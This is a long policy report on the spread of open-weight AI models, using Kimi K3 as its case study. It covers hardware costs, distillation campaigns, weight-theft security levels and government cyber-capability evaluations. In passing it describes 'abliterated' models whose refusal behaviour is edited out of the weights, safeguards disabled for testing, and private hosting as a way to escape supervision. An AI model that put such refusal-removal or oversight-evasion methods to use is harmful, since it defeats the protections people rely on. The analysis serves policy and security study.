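Most research on how weights spread uses records from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed weekly data on 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI's share of downloads fell sharply, while volunteers, community groups and, in 2025, Chinese companies gained share. The average size of downloaded models grew 17-fold. The paper also found a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize or adapt other developers' models and publish the results. A developer that restricts its own release therefore controls a shrinking part of the supply.

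In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) built family trees from records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the parent models that uploaders had named. They then compared related models on traits such as licence, language and documentation. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent, which suggests that many people were making the same changes. Licences drifted from restrictive towards permissive, often in breach of the original terms. Model descriptions also became shorter and relied more on templates. Warnings and conditions that a developer attaches to its weights can therefore disappear after a generation or two, even if nobody intends to remove them.

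Some uploaders do set out to remove safeguards. In a late-2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper reported that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" brings up about 7,000 models. (To abliterate a model is to find the pattern of activity behind its refusals and edit the weights to suppress it.) The search counts models by name, so it includes repackaged copies of the same model and misses altered models whose names contain neither word.

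Casper also described the adoption of open-weight models as exponential, citing work by Bhandari, Chen and Gao. In *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on Hugging Face* (2025), they counted the fine-tuned versions of each model over time and fitted a formula designed for scientific citations. Its three numbers represent how soon a model attracts attention, how long the attention lasts, and how attractive the model is relative to others. In this formula the count for any single model eventually levels off, so lasting exponential growth would have to come from a stream of new models. The count also doesn't measure how many people use each fine-tuned version, only that someone modified the model and published the result.

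Download counts are even less reliable. Hugging Face usually counts requests for a small settings file, so it can record a download when a program has only checked the file or fetched it again, as automated systems constantly do. A company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers may be counted once, and copies shared by torrent or between colleagues aren't counted at all. GrEarl's version of K3 had 1,182 downloads in a month, but few of them can have led to a working model, because each copy needs about 900 gigabytes of memory to run properly.

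Records from hosts come closer to measuring use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2025) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to many hosts. By late 2025, open-weight models were handling about a third of the tokens. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who like to switch between models, so the share in the wider economy is probably lower. The data also exclude people who run models on their own machines, who are the hardest to monitor.

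### What it takes to run Kimi K3

K3 can run on a single server with eight accelerators. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) states that the easiest way to run it is on eight of NVIDIA's B300s or eight of AMD's MI355Xs. It takes sixteen of NVIDIA's slightly older B200s, because the memory of eight is almost exactly the size of the file and leaves no room for the model's working data. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more linked accelerators, and Commey concludes from this that "downloadable" and "usable" remain far apart for anyone without such equipment. But that recommendation is for serving many customers efficiently, which takes many more accelerators than running the model at all.

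Memory is the main obstacle to running K3. Most of its 2.8 trillion parameters are in 896 "experts", blocks of weights that specialise during training. K3 uses only 16 experts for each token, so it does about as much arithmetic as a model with 104 billion parameters. But the choice of experts changes from one token to the next, so all of them have to be stored where they can be read quickly.

Quantization lowers this barrier but leaves it high. K3's weights are already in a four-bit format, so the easiest savings have already been made. *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, released by Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models locally, includes a 594-gigabyte version that Unsloth ran on four B200s. By Unsloth's own measurements, this version's first choice of the next token matches the full model's 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for an 861-gigabyte version. A different choice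 isn't always worse, but mistakes can build up over a long task. Quality also depends on who did the compression. Unsloth found that a volunteer's slightly larger file was far worse at predicting text, although Unsloth was judging a competitor. None of these tests measured how well the compressed models write software or find security flaws.

The 594-gigabyte version needs about 610 gigabytes of memory. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, the notes to another set of compressed versions, describes even a 540-gigabyte file as too big for most workstations, since well-equipped machines stop at 512. Unsloth suggests joining a Mac Studio to a second device with 128 gigabytes, which puts K3 within reach of a wealthy hobbyist. qtum, in *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, reports running compressed versions on eight older H100 accelerators with 2 terabytes of ordinary memory. On a machine with too little memory, the program has to fetch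 weights from disk, and this is painfully slow. In Unsloth's smallest version, the weights active for one token come to roughly:

594 gigabytes × (104 billion ÷ 2.8 trillion) ≈ 22 gigabytes

A fast consumer drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take about three seconds and a 1,000-token reply about 50 minutes. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would shorten this, but K3 also generates many reasoning tokens before it answers, which would add to the time.

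### Renting hardware and using other hosts

The server can be rented instead of bought. Spheron (2026), a company that rents out accelerators, advertised eight B300s at $53.92 an hour in November. This was a "spot" price, which is low because the company can take the machines back at short notice. At that rate, an eight-hour day costs about $430 and a month of continuous use about $39,000. A small criminal group could afford to rent the server for a day, and a university department for a month. Either would still need someone who can set it up, though this takes only a few commands with vLLM's published instructions when everything works.

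Using a copy that someone else hosts is even cheaper. Most of the hosts that Willison checked on OpenRouter on release day charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. vLLM measured K3 on sixteen accelerators at 118 tokens a second for a single user, and at 370 with a small helper model that predicts the next few tokens for K3 to check. At the higher speed, the accelerators produce about 1.3 million tokens an hour, which a host would sell for $20. Hosts can charge so little because they serve many customers at once on the same machines. Someone who works alone on a rented server pays several times as much per token, but no host reads their requests or can close their account.

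That privacy is useful to honest users too. Commey describes how Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its own systems in July 2026. Its staff first sent records of the attack to closed models, which refused to analyse them because they contained real attack commands. The staff then finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they had the hardware and expertise to run on their own machines. A small hospital in the same position would probably have had to find a more permissive host and send it the sensitive records.

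### Smaller models and ordinary computers

Many people who can't run a large model will settle for a smaller model derived from it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its R1 model in January 2025 together with six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. One of these, with about 33 billion parameters, could run on a single gaming graphics card. It scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, an exam of graduate-level science questions, according to Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's hosted o1-mini had reached the same score four months earlier.

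Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how soon frontier performance reaches consumer hardware. It plotted the scores of the leading open-weight models small enough to fit on the best gaming graphics card available at the time, and measured how far their trend lagged the frontier. The average delay was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on a broad test of knowledge, 6.3 on a composite index, and 12.4 in a contest where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI summarizes the delay as 6 to 12 months, using a card that cost less than $2,500.

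The data end in August 2025, so they don't cover K3 or any other model from 2026. If the delay has stayed the same, a model that runs on a gaming card will match the frontier of July 2026 in the first half of 2027 or shortly after. It would have to be a different model from K3, which has 70 times as many parameters as the card can hold.

Epoch AI's figure probably understates the delay for real work. Developers of small models are more likely to tune them for well-known tests, as the researchers point out, and people who voted on answers, which are harder to prepare for, saw a longer delay. The estimate also assumes short texts. A model keeps notes in memory on everything it has read and written so far, and Epoch AI allowed for 8,000 tokens of this, next to weights in a four-bit format:

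memory = weights + notes on the text so far + overhead

29 gibibytes ≈ 20 + 7 + 2

With those allowances, a card with 32 gigabytes (30 gibibytes) can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models often generate 20,000 tokens before they finish, which raises the middle term to 15 and cuts the largest model that fits to about 25 billion parameters. Finding a way into a company's network can take millions of tokens. The program can discard or summarise old text to save space, but the model then loses detail. The estimate is therefore a better guide to whether a model can answer exam questions on a home computer than to whether it can run a long cyberattack from one.

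### How fast costs fall

The price of a given level of performance has also dropped quickly for people who pay by the token. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that this decline is four times faster than the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries.

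In one well-known example, the cost of a given level of performance fell faster than average. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, with about 3-fold coming from better algorithms and the rest from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. The rate also varies with the test. The paper cites earlier work that found a fall of about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3-fold on another, so a regulator can't use a single rate to predict when a particular dangerous skill will become cheap.

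These prices are also of little use for judging control of the weights, because Roodman counted the cheapest model of any kind, including closed models such as GPT-5.6 Luna. Someone who wants to escape supervision needs a model they can run privately, and the cost of the cheapest one may fall at a different rate. The UK AI Security Institute's figures for mid-2026, which Commey reports, suggest that this cost can be very low. Processing 100 million tokens in a simulated network attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. With open-weight models, it cost $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are for equal amounts of text, not equal success, and are based on the developers' advertised prices instead of the cost of a private server.

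### Who gains when costs fall?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why cheaper AI need not close the gap between rich and poor users. The paper is about the cost of training models, which falls as chips improve and developers find better methods. Falling costs have an access effect, which is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. They also have a performance effect, which is that everyone, including the richest developer, gets more for the same money. The leaders can therefore keep discovering new capabilities first while older ones spread to others.

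A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that performance rises by the same amount every time effective computing power grows tenfold:

performance = k × log(efficiency × spending)

The gap between a rich developer and a poor one is then:

gap = k × log(rich developer's spending ÷ poor developer's spending)

Improvements in efficiency don't change the gap between a small team and a large company, because they move both up by the same amount. If efficiency improves tenfold, a team with $1 million can do what used to take $10 million, and a company with $1 billion can do what used to take $10 billion. The formula fails where performance has a ceiling. For example, once two models can both answer every question in an exam, more spending can't put either one ahead.

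The access effect matters most for abilities that are dangerous once they reach a fixed level. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous because another company has a better one. The performance effect matters where the better model can protect people from the worse one, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues therefore want the leading developers to test for new dangers and share what they find, so governments can prepare before the same abilities become widespread.

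Publishing weights produces an access effect all at once, because the new holders skip the cost of training. They still have to pay to run the model, so the richest keep an advantage. A group that rents one server can run K3 for a handful of tasks at a time, while a state or a large company can run thousands of copies, or let each copy reason for longer. *The Price of Progress* found that the best scores kept costing as much as before or more, even as any given score became cheaper, because developers spent the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models are less of a threat than they appear, since frontier models are becoming cheaper as well as better. That is much more reassuring about competition between companies than about misuse, since an attacker only needs a model that can beat the target's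 defences, which may be years out of date.

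## Can developers keep closed models from being copied?

Kimi K3 spread because Moonshot published it, but the strongest models of 2026 are closed. Rivals can still copy their abilities by training on their answers, and anyone who steals the weights gets the model itself. Companies can protect weights much as they protect other secrets, but they have more trouble keeping rivals from training on the answers, because they sell those answers to customers.

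### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the usual reference on weight theft. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 specialists in AI and security for it. The report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the money, skill and access behind them, and pairs each class with a security level that would probably stop it.

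| Security level | Attacks it should stop | Who might mount them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attempts (OC2) | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | Intelligence services that can run over 100 such operations a year |
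| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | The same few states, for a handful of targets |

The classes describe operations, not countries, so an agency might mount an OC4 attack on one company and an OC5 attack on another.

A company reaches SL2 mainly by applying ordinary security practices everywhere, such as updating software promptly and protecting logins. But SL2 relies on honest staff, and RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, fewer people can reach the weights, and they have to work through software designed to prevent copying. SL4 moves the most important protections into hardware. At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, apart from the copies used to serve customers.

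Those copies are the hardest to protect because they have to be online. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to get there. The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat, because moving terabytes is easier to notice than moving a document. But RAND's experts disagreed about how much limits on outgoing data would achieve.

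The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The higher levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

### What level have developers reached?

Developers don't publish their level on this scale. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most frontier developers are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few may have started on SL4. This is one person's estimate, but it fits Anthropic's stated aims. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard meant to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders. The standard did not cover states that specifically target the company, or insiders working for those states.

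If this is right, the companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined intelligence service. How far a stolen model would spread depends on what the thief wants. An intelligence service would have good reason to keep the model to itself, in which case the model would have one powerful new user and no one else would gain access. A thief who published the weights would make the model as widely available as K3.

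### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Nobody has publicly documented a theft of frontier weights from a developer's own systems. Bengio and colleagues found no such case as of December 2025, and none has emerged from the security incidents that became public in 2026. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks began with outsiders who had been given the files by the developers.

That record is weak evidence about spies. RAND notes that skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years, and several of its experts said the public never hears about most attacks by well-resourced states. The record is stronger evidence about thieves who would publish or sell what they took, since other people would notice a new model that behaved exactly like Claude.

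News reports sometimes describe incidents as leaks even though no weights were copied. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private chat group had been using the model since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor. The group was using a hosted service and had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. A security executive quoted in the article inferred that China must already have broken in too, but offered no evidence.

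Two cases in October 2026 also involved no reported loss of weights. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. That month, the security startup Cathedral also said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer details but no weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which Cathedral disputes.

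Cathedral's claim still matters for RAND's scale, which is based on what RAND judged each class of attacker could do in 2024. RAND warned that those abilities might change. If a startup's agents can do in half a day what used to take a skilled team, a company needs stronger defences to stay at the same level on the scale.

People can also steal know-how without taking the weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for passing AI trade secrets about Google's chips and data-centre software to two Chinese companies. RAND expects a model's design to be harder to protect than its weights, because many employees need to know it and one of them could leave with it memorised. A rival with the design would still have to pay to train the model.

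### How distillation works

To distil a closed model, a rival developer first collects prompts in an area it wants to improve, such as fixing bugs in large programs. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, puts a typical set at around a million prompts and says good ones are often the hardest part to get. The developer sends the prompts to the closed model and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then throws out the bad answers and trains its own model to predict the rest, one token at a time.

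This is cruder than the method Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015. They could see the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token, and trained the student to match all of these probabilities:

error = −sum over all tokens of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

A customer of a hosted model normally sees only the token that the model chose, so the measure of error has to be simpler:

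error = −log of the student's probability for the token the teacher wrote

If the teacher gives "doctor" a probability of 51 percent and "physician" 48 percent, the original method trains the student on both figures. A rival who buys answers sees only "doctor" until "physician" appears in another answer.

Developers then train the student with reinforcement learning. The student attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct attempts. The student has to make these attempts itself, because the training corrects its own tendencies, and a teacher's answers reflect different ones. Lambert calls the distilled examples the start of a "long, strenuous process".

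### What the student misses

Smaller student models usually lose more of the teacher's performance. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
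| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of R1's score on MATH but just over a third of R1's score on AIME, which is harder. On GPQA it scored 33.8 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four choices. Judging by MATH alone would overstate how much of R1's ability distillation had copied into the far smaller model.

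Distillation passes on only the abilities that show up in the teacher's collected answers, plus whatever the student can generalise from them. Copying the weights also transfers abilities that neither the developer nor the new holder knows about. Lee, Zhou and colleagues warn in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* that distillation can make models more alike and less able to handle complex or unfamiliar tasks.

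Anthropic argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that distilled models are also unlikely to keep the teacher model's protections against misuse. That is plausible, since a developer who wants better programming answers has little reason to collect refusals. But a developer who cared about safeguards could train the student model on the teacher's refusals.

Student models also pick up unwanted traits. Some Chinese models tend to call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's outputs. Teams building open models have also often found that a smaller teacher model works better than the strongest one.

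### How large were the campaigns?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The exchanges were mostly about programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

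OpenAI and Google also reported campaigns that month, and Lawfare cites one with 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini. These counts come from the companies that say they were harmed, and outsiders can't check them. The counts may also be too low, since they leave out campaigns the companies didn't notice.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much they improve a student model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from their exchanges, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model that the article's author, Lambert, helped build, used 20 billion tokens at the stage where developers would add such data. Lambert thinks the data MiniMax and Moonshot collected could have noticeably improved their models, but that DeepSeek's 150,000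 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

At about four characters per token, 400 billion tokens of answers for distillation come to 1.6 terabytes of text, almost the same size as Kimi K3's file. Sending the answers therefore takes about as long as sending the weights. But stolen weights work as soon as someone loads them, while a developer may need months to train a better model on the answers.

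The answers are cheap, however. At $15 per million tokens, Anthropic's early-2026 list price for output from its mid-range models, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, while developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions. The student's developer still has to pay for a base model, experiments and reinforcement learning, so the full saving is much smaller than those two numbers suggest. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach a similar range of abilities with several times less computing. It can save far more on a single narrow skill.

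### The American advisory and the Chinese replies

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They accused Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3.

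SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies connect DeepSeek's V3 and R1 with a campaign that targeted models including Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, before any of those three models came out, so their answers could have helped only with later versions. Older models are a likelier source for the originals. Just Security recounts that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service.

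The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training, not earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that $5.6 million understates the cost of building V3, but much of the missing cost may have nothing to do with distillation.

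They were more cautious about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. Reuters reporters who reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents found that the government encourages distillation without telling companies to use American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Chinese researchers had also described the practice openly. In one 2024 paper, a university team in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models.

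Chinese officials have mostly replied that distillation is normal. In July 2026, before the advisory, they told American officials that it was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. That month the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies distil Chinese models.

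At least one American company has used distillation, training its own model on answers from a Chinese one. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines did the first and largest stage of training for its Inkling model independently, then used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning it. Thinking Machines had permission, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, makes a similar distinction in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), where he defends legitimate distillation and condemns large covert campaigns. The American and Chinese governments therefore agree that the technique itself is acceptable, but disagree about what the Chinese companies did and whether it was wrong.

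The ministry also cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as a sign of independent work. A short interval makes it hard to learn much from the newest American model, but a developer could still have learned from earlier ones.

### How much of the narrowing gap does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

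*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, counters that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek showed that a model can learn to reason without that starting point. Alongside R1, it trained a version using only reinforcement learning on a base model, with no examples of step-by-step reasoning, though this version reasoned less efficiently and behaved oddly at times. The paper adds that American developers also buy reasoning examples, but from human experts. Chinese companies could do the same at home, at greater cost.

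Both sides have a stake in this debate. Anthropic sells closed models and favours tighter controls on chips for China. It has argued that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. Lambert builds open models, and Zyphra uses distillation.

The R1 experiment is good evidence that distillation isn't necessary for reasoning, but it can still save a great deal of time, which matters most to companies with little computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold gap. Present evidence supports calling distillation a meaningful head start, but not the main reason for these companies' progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would set some Chinese companies back temporarily and hurt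 small independent ones most.

The dispute over K3 is partly about timing. The agencies said that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to matter. Fable 5 was still new when Anthropic temporarily switched it off on 12 June, and Moonshot announced K3 five weeks later. In that time, Moonshot could have collected answers from Fable 5 and used some of them in the last stages of training, but it could hardly have based most of K3's training on them.

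### Does K3's weakness in hacking come from distillation?

K3 does well on general programming tests but scored less than half as high as the leading American models on a test of exploiting browser flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Anthropic blocks many requests for advanced hacking, so a company collecting Claude's answers would get many about ordinary programming but very few about attacks. The British and American institutes that ran the test had switched off these blocks on the American models, so the results included abilities that ordinary customers could not have accessed.

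If this is right, a developer's safeguards stop individual misuse and also keep dangerous skills out of the student models that rivals train. Simpler explanations also fit the results. Moonshot may have had less computing power or put less effort into teaching K3 to attack software. The UK AI Security Institute had already found that open-weight models trail by several months in cyber skills, and K3's scores are in line with that. Lambert also mentions a physics test on which American models are far ahead. Nobody blocks physics questions for safety reasons, so K3 can fall behind in a difficult subject without safeguards being the cause.

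K3's low score in one blocked subject could come from filtering or from ordinary lag. Comparing subjects would be a better test. If filtering explains the weakness, K3 should trail more in the parts of virology that Anthropic blocks than in equally difficult parts of biology that it doesn't.

### Can developers stop distillation?

Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that send thousands of similar prompts, checks some kinds of customer more carefully, and shares what it finds with other companies. Many developers hide the model's full reasoning from customers, which removes the part of the answer most useful for distillation. A company can also keep its best model for internal use or a few trusted customers, though it loses sales by doing so.

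The American agencies recommended giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, so that they don't move to another account. But a company that tests thousands of similar cases for its own product may look much like a distiller. If the developer mistakes an honest customer for a distiller, that customer gets worse answers and has no way to find out why.

Lambert doubts that developers can stop the practice entirely while they sell access through many channels, and published models make stopping it even harder. Anyone can run K3 privately, see all of its reasoning and collect as many answers as their hardware can produce, so a developer that wants to catch up with K3 doesn't need a Claude account.

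## How far do downloadable models trail the closed frontier?

By most estimates from 2026, the best open-weight models perform about as well as closed models that came out two to seven months earlier. One analysis of private tests puts the gap at eight to ten months. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests people use and which dates they compare.

### Measuring a release lag

To measure a release lag, researchers find the earliest closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight model on chosen tests, then count the time between the two releases. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which matched its scores on several tests, on 20 January 2025. The lag on those tests was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

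*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, applies this method to 17 tests. It sets score thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measures how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model passed each one. This gave about 110 lags. The analysis leaves out thresholds that no open-weight model has passed yet, so it measures how long past leads lasted. The length of the current lead would be more useful to defenders, but nobody can measure it until that lead ends.

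The measured lag also depends on which dates are compared. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, matched Claude Fable 5.1. The release lag was 64 days, from Fable 5.1's release to 4 November 2026, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days, which runs to 3 December, the date of the post. That figure is the age of the closed model that the best open-weight model can match, and it rises by one every day until someone publishes better weights. Moonshot had also been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, as *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that day. Counting to that date gives 52 days, but customers couldn't yet run a private copy.

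By the same method, the largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind at release and K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on 1 December. On 3 December, the best Chinese model was about three months behind the closed frontier on this index, and the best American one was about six months behind.

### AISI's July 2026 study

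The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most detailed measurements of the gap in hacking ability. In July 2026 it compared two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on 70 narrow tasks. The tasks cover skills such as attacking websites, breaking ciphers and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten.

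Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. On average, GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older and behind the cyber frontier.

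AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. GLM-5.2 fits that range, but V4-Pro's lag on the network must be longer than 7 months. In internal tests, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had used other organisations' data to put the general gap at 4 to 8 months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures are a fairer comparison than the cost of 100 million tokens on the simulated network, because the models achieved equal results. However, they cover only tasks easy enough for both models to solve reliably and, like the token costs, are based on advertised prices.

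AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities. It has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, and it treats the network results as weaker evidence. When a model stalls halfway through a network, AISI can't tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task. The networks also had no defenders or security software, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms.

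Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 465* that GLM-5.2 was further behind on the network than on the narrow tasks because open-weight models can look strong on tests but generalise less well than closed ones. AISI's results are consistent with this, but one model stalling on one kind of test is weak evidence for it.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Just before Moonshot published K3's weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a few tests because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited what they could run.

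One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model receives a flawed version of V8 along with the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

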